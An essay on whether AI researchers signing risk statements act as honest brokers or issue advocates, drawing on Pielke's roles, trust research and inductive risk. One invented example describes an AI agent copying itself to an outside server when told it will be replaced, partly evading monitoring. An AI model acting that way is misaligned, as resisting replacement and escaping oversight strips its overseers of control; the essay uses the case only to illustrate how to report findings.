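# Scientists as Honest Brokers or Issue Advocates in AI Risk Statements

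## The dispute over scientists who sign demands about AI

Scientists who study artificial intelligence (AI) have signed several public statements about its dangers, and the statements differ in how much they ask for. In May 2023 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence warning in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but proposes no remedy. Hinton and Bengio later signed two statements that make demands. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on building AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The other is an open letter of October 2026. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international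 body to enforce safety standards* (2026), its roughly 400 signatories want an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems capable of cyberattacks.

Critics of scientists who sign demands about AI argue that knowing how AI systems behave does not make anyone an authority on whether a state should ban them, since that also depends on economics, law, foreign relations and how much risk people are willing to accept. They add that a researcher who signs may come to look like another campaigner, and the public may then discount the researcher's warnings too. Defenders reply that someone who believes a technology could kill everyone, and has some idea what to do about it, should not withhold that idea. Much of the dispute is over whether AI researchers should be what the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. calls issue advocates, who try to narrow the choice of policies, or honest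 brokers, who clarify or widen it and leave the decision to others.

### What credibility consists of

Credibility is how far an audience considers a speaker competent, honest and well-meaning. Aristotle required much the same of a persuasive speaker (practical intelligence, a virtuous character and good will), and modern questionnaires measure similar qualities. *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015) presents one for scientists whom people encounter online. Readers of an invented science blog rated its author on pairs of opposite adjectives, and the ratings fell into three groups: expertise, or competence (pairs such as competent–incompetent and qualified–unqualified); integrity (such as sincere–insincere and honest–dishonest); and benevolence, or goodwill (such as moral–immoral and considerate–inconsiderate).

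The parts are distinct, but damage to one also damages the others. In a further experiment, 137 people, most of them young and well educated, read descriptions of six invented authors and rated each on a seven-point scale. One was a neurologist accused of releasing a drug for his company, mainly for profit, without properly studying its side effects. His goodwill score averaged 1.88, against 5.87 for a neurologist who wanted his research to help patients. His expertise score was also lower, at 4.74 against 5.91, although little in his description concerned his knowledge of neurology.

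Nobody thinks that signing an open letter makes a computer scientist worse at computer science, so if a demand harms trust, the harm probably begins with perceived integrity or goodwill and reaches perceived competence only by spreading from there. An experiment in the article *Public perception of scientists* fits this: respondents trusted scientists with a party allegiance less than independent ones, but the gap was smaller when the question was about qualifications. Scientists also have less trust to lose on integrity and goodwill, because people generally rate their competence above both, according to studies reviewed in *‘Follow the science’*, an article on trust in experts during the coronavirus pandemic.

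However, the questionnaire leaves out impartiality, which critics of advocacy say a signatory gives up. Hendriks and colleagues tried the pair impartial–partial but dropped it because answers to it did not line up with any of the questionnaire's three parts. A scientist might therefore keep good marks on all three parts while listeners conclude that the scientist has taken a side, and an experiment that measured only those parts would not detect this.

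Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, interviewed 47 climate scientists in the United States and Britain in 2018. Some mainly feared losing the respect of colleagues, who judge their research and vouch for it. Experiments on the general public don't address that fear, which may be as real among AI researchers as among climatologists.

Credibility in any of these senses depends on what the audience thinks of the scientist, so a fraud can be rated more credible than an honest researcher. *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* (Barimah, 2024) sets out conditions for warranted trust that come from the philosophers Gürol Irzik and Faik Kurtulmus. The scientist must believe the claim and report it honestly and completely, and the claim must come from reliable research that the scientist carried out. The listener must take the scientist's word as a reason to believe the claim, and must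 have good reasons to think that the research was reliable and the report honest.

Signing a demand does not by itself change a scientist's research or how honestly it was reported. If a researcher's experiments on deceptive AI systems were sound before signing, they are still sound afterwards. Listeners who trust the experiments less because of the signature may be making a mistake, but they may also be right if it reveals a commitment that had already biased the researcher's reading of the evidence. Warnings of extinction are harder to assess because no experiment measures the probability of extinction. Such a warning is a judgement that goes beyond anyone's data, so the condition about reliable research is hard to apply to it, whether or not the scientist adds a demand.

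### Four kinds of sentence

Many sentences fall somewhere between a "warning" and a "demand," so a four-step scale sorts them better. The examples are invented, and all concern the same danger.

1. Descriptive: the speaker says that a danger exists. "An AI agent could copy itself out of a test environment onto servers that its developers cannot reach."
2. Evaluative: the speaker says that the danger is grave, or that it should be a priority. "An escape of this kind would be a disaster, and preventing one should be a global priority."
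3. Directional: the speaker says that someone should reduce or regulate the danger, without saying how. "Governments should regulate the testing of AI agents."
4. Specific: the speaker asks for a particular measure. "Parliament should forbid the testing of AI agents on any computer with an internet connection."

An open letter often has several kinds of sentences, so the sentence is the unit to classify. A letter with only descriptive and evaluative sentences is a risk statement, and a letter with a specific sentence makes a prescriptive demand. Directional sentences are harder to classify because signatories use them to ask for action, but a legislator could not tell from them which bill to vote for.

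Messling and colleagues describe an earlier scale of this kind for climate science, the "science–advocacy continuum", which runs from objective to normative judgements. One of their interviewees preferred a single line drawn at the word "should", so that anyone who says what people should do, or even what they should know, is an advocate. By that test, the evaluative example above is already advocacy. Messling and colleagues define advocacy as a plea on behalf of something, made with the intent that others believe and act likewise. Unlike the four steps, which classify a statement only by its wording, this definition takes the speaker's motive into account.

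The wording of the 2025 call for a prohibition is open to argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell signed it and then described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", in a comment in The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. He saw it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The call is specific, because it names a prohibition and the conditions for lifting it, but a signatory who reads it as Russell does could honestly deny having demanded a ban.

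### How a demand could weaken a warning

A simple example with made-up numbers helps explain the fear that advocacy reduces a scientist's credibility. Suppose a listener thinks a particular danger from AI has a 10% chance of being real. A scientist whom the listener considers impartial would warn of the danger with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.1 if it were not. Out of 1,000 such possible dangers, 100 are real, and the scientist warns of 90 of those and 90 of the 900 that are not. Half of the warnings are true, so a listener who hears one should raise their estimate from 10% to 50%.

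Suppose instead that the listener thinks the scientist is partisan, wants strict controls on AI, and would sound the alarm with probability 0.95 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. Out of 1,000 possible dangers, 100 of them real, this scientist would warn of 95 real ones and 540 unreal ones. Only 95 of the 635 warnings would be true, so the listener should move from 10% to about 15%. The wording of the warning and the evidence behind it may be identical in the two cases, and the listener doesn't have to think the partisan scientist is lying. The warning is less persuasive only because the listener believes this scientist would probably have given it even if the danger were not real.

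Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, give this reasoning a general form. In their model, testimony ranges from following the truth, for an unbiased expert, to following the source's political side, for a fully biased source, and most sources lie somewhere between. Bias may be deliberate, or it may be sincere and come from one-sided information or poor reasoning. They tested the model by showing 145 British participants short dialogues in which one character tells another what a source has said about a new government policy. The source might be the head of a neutral research institute or the head of one that always sides with the governing party. Participants then estimated how strongly the second character should now believe that the policy was good. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer was always within 0.10 of the model's prediction. The result supports the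 logic of the example, but because participants were reasoning on behalf of somebody else about invented policies in an invented country, it does not establish the numbers that real listeners attach to an AI researcher who has signed a petition.

A warning with no demand attached can arouse suspicion too. In the earlier example of 1,000 dangers, suppose the listener thinks the scientist is equally likely to be impartial or partisan. The impartial scientist would have issued 180 warnings and the partisan 635, so a warning is itself evidence of partisanship, and the listener's suspicion should rise from 50% to 78%. If the listener had already put the chance of danger at 60%, suspicion of partisanship would rise from 50% to only 58%. The bare warning therefore raises suspicion most among the people who most doubted the danger. Experiments on everyday claims show that people do reason in this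 direction. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found that an unexpected claim, such as a nurse's advice to take valium for a severe cough, lowered people's opinion of the person who made it. To many people the claim that AI might end humanity is surely at least as unexpected.

A demand may also make a scientist more credible. It may persuade listeners that the scientist means the warning, since someone who believes that everyone could die would be expected to ask for action. It may also raise goodwill by looking like concern for the public. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, presented 2,453 American adults with a scientist who either only gave information or also backed a solution, on topics from influenza to climate change. Backing a solution raised credibility in some conditions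 and lowered it in one. Much depended on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

Bias can even make a warning more convincing when the warning goes against that bias. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, took this point from a model by the political scientist Randall Calvert and applied it to foreign policy. A leader can learn something from a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation that a neutral adviser's could not reveal. Suppose a scientist at an AI company is reluctant to speak up, and warns with probability 0.5 if a danger is real and 0.02 if it is not. Out of the 1,000 dangers, 100 of them real, this scientist would warn of 50 real ones and 18 unreal ones. A warning should therefore raise the listener's estimate that a danger is real from 10% to about 74%, compared with 50% for a warning from the impartial scientist.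 A demand for rules that would hurt the signatory's own employer might carry similar weight, but it would carry much less with a listener who suspects that talk of dangerously powerful AI is good for sales.

### Three questions that need separate answers

Whether trust falls when scientists sign demands is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the audience, the aspect of credibility and the policy they call for. The effect may also differ between trust in the signatory and trust in scientists at large. A listener could think no worse of Bengio, for example, and still come to see AI research as a political movement.

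Scientists disagree about whether they should engage in advocacy even if it does not reduce public trust. When a 2017 experiment suggested that Americans were fairly tolerant of advocacy by climate scientists, the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the finding but warned colleagues not to treat it as a "green light" (quoted in the publisher's release *Public may be more accepting of advocacy*, 2017). Several of the climate scientists whom Messling and colleagues interviewed thought that because lay people cannot easily tell where a scientist's expertise ends, a scientist who pronounces on matters beyond it misuses a position of authority. If they are right, high public trust makes the misuse worse, since more people will follow the advice. Other interviewees thought it was wrong to stay silent, and compared doing so to a doctor keeping a cancer diagnosis from a patient. On their view,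 scientists might have to speak out even if doing so reduced their credibility. Survey results cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what scientists owe the public.

The advice to state the risk and stop there assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a risk statement can be free of prescription. One interviewee told of a colleague who claimed to give only the facts, and asked why the colleague had picked those facts and that controversy. Another said that research tracing damage to climate change makes audiences suspect an agenda because it sounds like blame, even when the scientist recommends nothing. One scientist who had kept quiet on climate policy reported being accused of advocating for the other side. AI researchers who describe only the danger could meet the same suspicion, particularly where the only obvious response is to stop building the technology.

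## Pielke's four roles for scientists in policy

Roger Pielke Jr. argues that a scientist who recommends nothing may still be an advocate. His book *The Honest Broker* (2007) sorts the ways experts deal with politics into four roles and adds a fifth kind of behaviour, which he condemns. He recalls in Free Mind Podcast's *Roger Pielke Jr. Podcast Transcript* (2023) that he came to the subject by hearing two groups complain about each other. As an undergraduate he worked with ozone-layer scientists who thought the world would be better if policymakers understood science. He later worked for the science committee of the US House of Representatives, where people thought it would be better if scientists understood politics.

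### Two views of science and two views of democracy

Pielke derives the four roles from two disagreements, one of which is about how knowledge leads to policy. On the "linear model", people first agree on the facts, then reach political agreement, and then act. Some who hold this view go further and think the facts can compel a particular policy. In *Devaluing Science* (2007), a review of Pielke's book, the law professor Jonathan Adler quotes Pielke's definitions of both versions. Pielke calls the alternative the "stakeholder model". On this model, the people who will use the research influence what scientists study, and nobody expects policy-relevant science to be free of values.

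The other disagreement is about democracy. Pielke names one view after James Madison, the fourth US president. It holds that interest groups compete, and that scientists put their knowledge at the service of one group or another, as any other political advocate would. He names the opposing view after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. It holds that experts should clarify the choices so that others can make them. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies who reviewed the book in American Scientist (2008), thought "guided democracy" might be a better name for this second view. Combining the two disagreements gives four roles:

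| | Interests compete (Madison) | Experts set out choices (Schattschneider) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge leads straight to policy (linear model) | Pure scientist | Science arbiter |
| Knowledge develops together with its users (stakeholder model) | Issue advocate | Honest broker |

A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no part in decisions. Someone who believes that research will reach policy without their help, and that interest groups will pick up whatever supports them, has no reason to do more. Pielke doubts that anyone fully fits this description, because funders usually expect research to be useful. A science arbiter also puts the facts first, but believes that experts have a duty to answer decision-makers' factual questions, and does so without recommending a policy. Pielke's example is an expert committee that advises on whether to approve a vaccine.

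An issue advocate uses science to help one side win, often by narrowing the choices to one, while an honest broker clarifies the choices or adds new ones. In the book, Pielke imagines a visitor who asks where to eat in an unfamiliar town. The pure scientist tells the visitor what makes a diet healthy, and the arbiter, like a hotel concierge, answers the visitor's questions. The advocate recommends a favourite restaurant, while the broker gives information about all of them. In a later online introduction to the framework, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke compares the broker to the travel website Expedia, which shows customers the flights they could take without telling them which to choose.

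Pielke's fifth category is stealth issue advocacy, which means arguing for a policy while claiming only to report the science. His usual example is the claim that climate science says the world must halve its emissions by 2030. The claim omits the condition that the world wants a good chance of keeping warming to 1.5 degrees, a target politicians chose by negotiation. Stealth advocates need not be lying, because some do not admit even to themselves that they are taking sides.

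Pielke saw an example of this in the reaction to *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg disputed much of the pessimism about the environment. *Scientific American* published a series of attacks on the book under a heading about science defending itself. Pielke thought an accurate heading would have described one political outlook defending itself against another, but would have carried far less authority. Jasanoff was less troubled by the episode. One of Lomborg's critics, the environmental scientist John Holdren, had called it a scientific duty to expose the book's errors, and she thought he might well have been defending the careful, collective weighing of evidence. Any factual errors in the book would still be errors, whatever Holdren's political views.

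### Tornadoes and abortion

To choose a role, a scientist should consider whether the people deciding share the relevant values and whether the facts are reasonably certain. Pielke asks readers to imagine being in an auditorium with 50 other people when someone announces that a tornado is approaching. Everyone wants to survive, so whether they go down to the basement depends on when and where the tornado will strike and how strong it is. He then asks readers to imagine the same group deciding whether to permit abortion in their community. Research on fetal development or the safety of different procedures may inform their debate, but no amount of research would make the two sides agree.

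Facts can settle a decision only when people share values and uncertainty is low, as with the tornado. A scientist can then act as an arbiter, or as a pure scientist if no decision-maker needs an answer. When values conflict or uncertainty is high, *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (Dotson, 2022) explains that the only honest roles left for a scientist who wants to influence the outcome are issue advocate and honest broker.

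When scientists treat a dispute over values, such as abortion, as if facts could settle it, as they can when a tornado approaches, people fight over their values by disputing the science. This happened with embryonic stem cell research. Supporters stressed the cures it might bring and opponents stressed the promise of adult stem cells, but their underlying disagreement was about the moral status of the embryo.

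### AI risk under the same test

Pielke seems not to have applied this test to warnings about AI. His *How AI Tools are Changing Research, Communication, and Education* (2026) discusses AI as a tool for researchers. He used it to build four public websites of climate and energy data for less than $10,000, and estimates that the same work would have cost about $3 million at his old university. The following application of his scheme to AI risk is therefore not his, and he might dispute parts of it.

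Human extinction from AI resembles the tornado in that almost nobody wants to die, but differs in that experts disagree about whether the threat exists. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that neither Cooper nor anyone else needed to worry about that scenario. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species, and in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity and the internet.

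Values differ too, even among people who agree that extinction would be the worst outcome. Some would accept a small chance of it in return for new medicines, and others would accept none. People also disagree about how much power to give a regulator, and whether it would be worse for a rival country to build the most capable systems first. Either the conflict of values or the uncertainty would be enough to rule out the arbiter's role on what to do about extinction risk.

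A signatory who claims only to state facts about extinction may therefore be a stealth advocate, if the purpose of signing is to move governments towards restrictions. The one-sentence warning of May 2023, quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, says that reducing the risk "should be a global priority". Pielke counts even support for a "direction of travel" as advocacy, so signing the warning is probably a mild form of it. He would object only if the signatory presented it as pure science. An open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments, and hardly anyone could sign it and deny wanting a particular policy. On Pielke's scheme, then, signatories of the warning are at greater risk of stealth advocacy than signatories of the letter.

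Pielke might also object to some of the vocabulary. Speaking about climate change, he told Freedom Research that "crisis" is not a scientific term, and that phrases such as "existential threat" belong to politics and advocacy rather than to scientific assessments. "Extinction" is easier to defend because it names a definite event. Calling the risk a "priority", however, ranks it against other things governments might spend money and attention on.

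Some narrower questions within AI risk resemble the tornado example. Whether a particular AI agent can get out of a particular test environment is a factual question that repeated trials can settle, and nearly everyone concerned wants to know the answer. Marcus made a similar distinction among Coxon's remarks. He thought that Coxon, after about three years at the two companies, could testify to what people there were thinking, but that some of his other claims were speculative or outside his expertise. The test therefore works best on one question at a time, and a scientist could be an arbiter on one question and an advocate on the next.

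### One finding, five ways of speaking

Suppose a laboratory runs 200 trials of an AI agent that manages hospital records. In each trial, the agent reads a message that a newer system will replace it. In 14 trials it copies itself to an outside server, and the hospital's monitoring software detects 9 of these copies. The finding and the sentences below are invented.

- The pure scientist publishes a paper: "In 14 of 200 trials, the agent copied itself to an outside server after reading that a newer system would replace it."
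- The science arbiter answers a health minister who has asked whether present software would catch the copying: "It caught 9 copies out of 14, so it would probably miss some, but 14 cases are too few to say what share."
- The issue advocate addresses the public: "I don't think we should accept any risk of this with patients' records, and Parliament should ban the agent from hospitals."
- The honest broker reports to a parliamentary committee: "You could ban the agent, allow it only on computers with no outside connection, make its developer pay for any escape, or leave the choice to hospitals. A ban would prevent the most escapes, but hospitals would lose the staff time that the agent saves."
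- The stealth issue advocate speaks to a journalist: "I take no side in politics, but the results show that hospitals cannot use this agent."

As in the claim about emissions, the stealth advocate has left a condition unstated. The claim that hospitals cannot use the agent assumes that 14 copies in 200 trials is more than they should tolerate. Someone else might tolerate that many if the agent also prevented fatal prescription mistakes, and the trials can't show who is right.

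A scientist who opposes regulation can do the same by saying that 200 trials are not enough evidence for a law. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad it would be to act wrongly or to wait wrongly, a problem philosophers call inductive risk. Adler points out that some stealth advocates exaggerate scientific certainty while others exaggerate uncertainty. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that people often call for "evidence-based" policy as a pretext for delay, and compares large technology companies' influence on AI research with tobacco companies' influence on public health research.

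Pielke's roles depend on what speakers are trying to do and whether they admit it, as well as on their wording. The pure scientist's sentence above is entirely descriptive, but it would be stealth advocacy if its author held it back until the night before a vote on the ban, hoping to swing the vote while claiming no interest in it. Stealth advocacy is therefore hard to prove, and an innocent scientist accused of it would find the charge hard to rebut.

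### Open advocates and committees

Pielke regards open advocacy by scientists as legitimate, though the title of his book could be read as a rebuke to those who sign demands. In the book's closing chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (2007), he says that issue advocates have a "noble role" in any democracy, and that scientists may lend their stature to a cause as other citizens do. He also thinks that academics who live on public money are obliged to take part in policy in some way. His interviewer on the Free Mind Podcast described a scientist who explains what the evidence implies for a climate target, admits to a personal concern about missing it, and therefore wants to stop oil production. Pielke called that "perfectly fine". He asks scientists to be open about their advocacy, but he doesn't ask them to swap a scientist's hat for a citizen's, because he doubts that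 people can step outside their values so neatly.

Pielke would therefore not condemn an AI researcher who signs a call for prohibition and says that doing so reflects a personal judgement about how much risk to accept. Signing may still reduce people's trust in the researcher. In the same interview, Pielke compared scientists who loudly proclaim their political beliefs to a doctor who starts an appointment by saying he loves a certain drug and prescribes it to all his patients. A patient would wonder whose interests the doctor was serving, even though the doctor had hidden nothing.

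Pielke is not entirely consistent about what damages trust. In the book he warned that stealth advocacy would lead the public to see scientific conclusions as extensions of scientists' politics. In the interview he called stealth advocacy a separate issue from the general loss of trust in institutions, and put more of the blame on open partisanship among academics, who lean further left than the public. If his later view is right, scientists who advocate openly are being honest but can still harm their reputations.

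Pielke thinks arbitration and honest brokering are "best done by committee". Experts often disagree about what the science shows and which policies are possible, every expert has biases, and hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a decision. He wants authoritative bodies with good connections to policymakers to do this work. Even a fair-minded AI researcher can therefore hardly be an honest broker alone. Gathering signatures does not solve the problem, because a brokering committee needs members who disagree, and the researchers who signed the open letter of October 2026 did so because they already agreed with it.

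A researcher who wants to say what governments should do about extinction can therefore either advocate openly or join a suitable committee, but few such committees exist for AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of a single body that could form an expert consensus as one reason AI is hard to regulate. Pielke concedes that a debate can do without brokers when advocacy groups together cover the range of choices. The AI debate has advocates for a prohibition and advocates for leaving companies alone, but legislators may know less about what each measure in between would cost and prevent, and a committee could help them most with those measures.

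### Objections to the scheme

Choosing which options to list is a political act. A committee that offered a government licensing, audits and legal liability for AI companies, but left out prohibition and doing nothing, would have made much of the decision before anyone voted. Even with a complete list, someone has to choose the order of the options and which consequences to mention. Dotson draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that no expert has the time, information or freedom from values to identify the correct policy, and that every analysis serves some constituency. Pielke could accept most of this, since he too rejects the idea of value-free advice on contested questions, which is one reason he prefers committees. A committee with varied members is more likely to notice a missing option, and it can publish its reasons for leaving something out.

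A committee with varied membership can still fail. Bruce Smith, reviewing the book in *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* (2008), noted that Pielke accuses the United Nations' climate panel of stealth advocacy and then recommends broad committees as a protection against it, although the panel is itself a broad committee. Smith also asked how anyone would apply the categories to a real organisation. The panel might be trying to arbitrate or broker and slipping into stealth advocacy by mistake, or it might be doing all three in different parts of its work. He thought the honest broker was "a unicorn" if the term meant an individual with no interests or prior values.

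Tran and colleagues had difficulty telling the roles apart when they applied Pielke's typology to 2,664 public comments on AI that organisations and individuals had sent to US federal agencies. They counted the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as comments from businesses, and drew on every type of source, so Tran and colleagues described these organisations as honest brokers. They placed universities, which cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, closer to science arbiters, and described businesses as issue advocates. But a long and varied list of sources is weak evidence that its author wants to leave the choice open, because an organisation can cite research, laws and news articles all in support of a single ban. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not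 record which options a comment endorsed.

Pielke defends the four roles as ideal types that give people a vocabulary for discussing what they are doing, and says nobody should expect a real committee to match one of them all the time. That seems fair, but the vocabulary is less useful for judging other people than for examining oneself. A signature on a risk statement is not enough evidence to accuse a particular AI researcher of stealth advocacy.

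The law can also turn an arbiter's answer into a decision. Adler criticizes Pielke for attributing the mixing of science and politics mainly to scientists' choices. Under the US Clean Air Act, once the Environmental Protection Agency concludes that a pollutant endangers public health, it must regulate that pollutant, so interest groups fight over the scientific finding instead of the policy. A law that banned any AI system found capable of copying itself would have the same effect. The testers would come under pressure from both sides, and their factual finding would decide whether a system was banned, even if they didn't want it to.

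Jasanoff objects that the boundary between issues like the tornado and issues like abortion moves as knowledge grows. As people learned about climate change, for example, they came to see some habits they had considered private choices as harmful. By the same reasoning, the risk of extinction from AI might come to look more like the tornado if tests repeatedly showed AI systems escaping human control, though the evidence would have to be much stronger than the 14 copies in the invented trials.

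She also denies that widening the options always serves the public. Her example is the Warnock Commission, which in 1984 advised Britain to permit research on human embryos up to 14 days old and forbid it afterwards. The experts narrowed the choice, and politicians and the public found the result acceptable. A broker who gave every position on embryos equal treatment might have prolonged the dispute and lent respectability to positions that did not deserve it. AI researchers could have the same worry about a list of policy options that puts companies' voluntary promises beside binding rules, as if the two offered similar protection.

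Pielke's definition of a broker includes clarifying the options, so a committee with good evidence that companies break voluntary commitments should say so when it lists such commitments as an option. As a broker, it should not leave the option out because its members dislike it. The Warnock Commission went further and recommended a rule, which in Pielke's terms makes it an open advocate, a role he does not object to. Jasanoff's example does show that a committee can sometimes do more good by recommending one policy than by listing several.

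Dotson would add Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan" to Pielke's roles. A thoughtful partisan openly takes a side but works on solutions that opponents could accept. Scientists at the Toxics Use Reduction Institute in Massachusetts work this way. They help companies find affordable, less poisonous substitutes for the chemicals they use, without first having to prove how much harm each chemical does. An AI researcher who favoured strict controls could do the same by building better monitoring software for AI agents, which a company might adopt without sharing the researcher's fears.

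Pielke's two cases help least in emergencies. People facing the tornado agree on what they want and can find out what is coming, while the abortion debate has no deadline. A danger from AI might be both disputed and urgent. Dotson remarks that honest brokering can look feckless when policy has stalled, and a scientist who expects a catastrophe within a few years will not be content to list policy options. Pielke would presumably tell such a scientist to advocate openly. He does not think uncertainty is a reason to wait, and he holds that people can rightly decide, through politics, to act against a danger that may not be real.

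Pielke warns about what happens to evidence once governments have decided to act, using the Iraq war as his example. The US government justified its invasion by the possibility that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Pielke argues that the commitment to strike first made certainty so important that intelligence turned into advocacy. Overselling the intelligence, he says, discredited the agencies and made similar decisions harder afterwards. AI researchers who overstate their confidence to get governments to act in time could likewise find that nobody believes their next warning.

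## Whether a risk can be described without value judgements

The advice to state the danger from AI and leave the remedy to others works only if a scientist can state the danger without taking a side. Many philosophers of science doubt that this is possible, at least where a mistake would hurt people. They criticize the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging whether evidence supports a claim.

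### The case for neutrality

The sociologist Max Weber wanted scholars to keep facts separate from their political commitments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* follows him in dividing research into four stages: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting or rejecting an answer, and applying the result. Few people object to values in the first and last stages. A researcher may study deceptive AI because she finds it frightening, and a government may use her results to write a law. The value-free ideal concerns the middle two stages. It still allows scientists to prefer accurate or simple theories there, on the grounds that accuracy and simplicity are signs of truth.

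Weber also denied that a compromise is more scientific than an extreme. An AI researcher who favours licensing companies is not neutral merely because others want a ban or no rules at all.

The sociologist Robert Merton counted disinterestedness among the norms of science. He thought that scientific institutions restrain scientists, mainly because rivals check each other's work. He did not suppose that scientists are less selfish than other people.

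Another argument for neutrality is the rule, usually traced to the philosopher David Hume, that no "ought" follows from facts alone. Suppose a planned AI system has a 5% chance of killing everyone. The conclusion that governments should forbid it needs another premise, such as that nobody may impose a 5% chance of death on people who have not agreed to it. Most people would accept that premise, so it is easy to overlook, and a stealth advocate leaves it out.

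Gregor Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) adds a democratic reason for the ideal. If experts' moral views enter the findings governments rely on, a few experts will help choose society's goals, which its legitimate institutions should choose. In *Du Bois' democratic defence of the value free ideal*, Bright finds a related argument in the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who thought science had to uphold the ideal to keep the public's trust.

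All of this is a reason not to pass off a demand as a finding. It would also be a reason not to give warnings if every warning required a moral judgement.

### Rudner's argument and the threshold for a warning

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements simply by doing their job. His argument runs as follows.

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
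2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one may be wrong.
3. A scientist must therefore decide whether the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) illustrates the fourth step with a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of ball bearings for roller skates. Suppose that, given tests on samples, the two batches are equally likely to be sound. A sensible person might still accept the bearings and reject the vaccine, because a mistake about the vaccine could give children polio. This is the problem of inductive risk, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel.

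The same reasoning gives a threshold for warnings. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, L_false the loss from a false alarm, and L_miss the loss from a missed danger. A scientist who warns faces an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_false, because the loss occurs only if the danger is unreal. A scientist who keeps quiet faces an expected loss of p × L_miss. Warning has the smaller expected loss when

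p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 1/2, and the scientist should warn only when the danger is more likely than not. If missing the danger would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/100.

Suppose two scientists, Jones and Brown, have read the same evidence and both put the probability of some danger at 5%. Jones thinks missing a real danger would be four times as bad as raising a false alarm, which might hold back useful medicines. Brown thinks it would be 99 times as bad. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, warning has an expected loss of 0.95 for both. Silence has an expected loss of 0.20 by Jones's values and 4.95 by Brown's, so Jones should keep quiet and Brown should warn. They agree about every fact and neither has reasoned badly, so Jones's silence depends on a value judgement as much as Brown's warning does.

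The example also shows that listeners learn little from a warning if they do not know the speaker's threshold for giving one. A warning from Brown means that the probability is above 1%, while one from Jones would mean that it is above 20%. Brown will also raise more false alarms than Jones over a career, and listeners who do not know Brown's threshold could easily mistake this for partisanship.

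If extinction would be a million times as bad as a false alarm, the formula puts the threshold at about one in a million, and scientists would have to warn of almost anything. However, L_miss should include only the harm that the warning would have prevented. If one researcher's warning had one chance in 10,000 of averting extinction, the ratio of losses would fall from a million to 100, and the threshold would rise to just under 1%. L_false should include the harm done when people stop listening to later warnings. Nobody has good figures for either loss, so two honest researchers could set thresholds that differ by a factor of hundreds.

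A low threshold for warning does not justify exaggeration. At 5%, Brown may say that AI could kill everyone and that people should take the possibility seriously, but not that it will do so. Isaac Levi, another philosopher, made a similar distinction in reply to Rudner. In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Henschen (2021) summarises Levi's view that decisions about how to act presuppose value judgements but decisions about what to believe do not, and that a scientist as such only has to decide what to believe. This may mean that a researcher's private opinion can be neutral, but signing a public warning is an act, so on Levi's account the decision to sign presupposes value judgements.

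Levi also thought that a profession's shared standards, such as a 5% cut-off in statistical tests, could spare individual scientists from weighing consequences. AI researchers have no shared standard for how probable extinction must be before they warn of it, so each signatory has to choose one.

### Reporting the probability instead

Jeffrey rejected Rudner's first step. He thought scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let others decide what to do. For example, a doctor who means to inoculate children needs more confidence that a vaccine is free of active virus than a vet who means to inoculate pet monkeys. If a scientist accepts the hypothesis once for both uses, the standard will be too lax for the doctor or too strict for the vet. A single probability serves both, because each can compare it with their own threshold.

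On this view, Jones and Brown should both have reported "5%" and left the warning to somebody else. This is good advice for narrow questions about AI. If testers measured and reported how often an agent copies itself to outside servers, a hospital could reject the agent and a laboratory with no outside connections could accept it, and the testers would not have to choose between their needs.

Researchers have no agreed method for estimating the probability that AI will cause human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes estimates of "P(doom)", the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, as subjective assessments of factors such as how soon powerful systems will arrive and how hard they will be to control. People also don't all mean the same thing by "doom". Better data is hard to collect because, as *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out, even indirect evidence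 usually requires building powerful AI, which would increase the risk if there is one.

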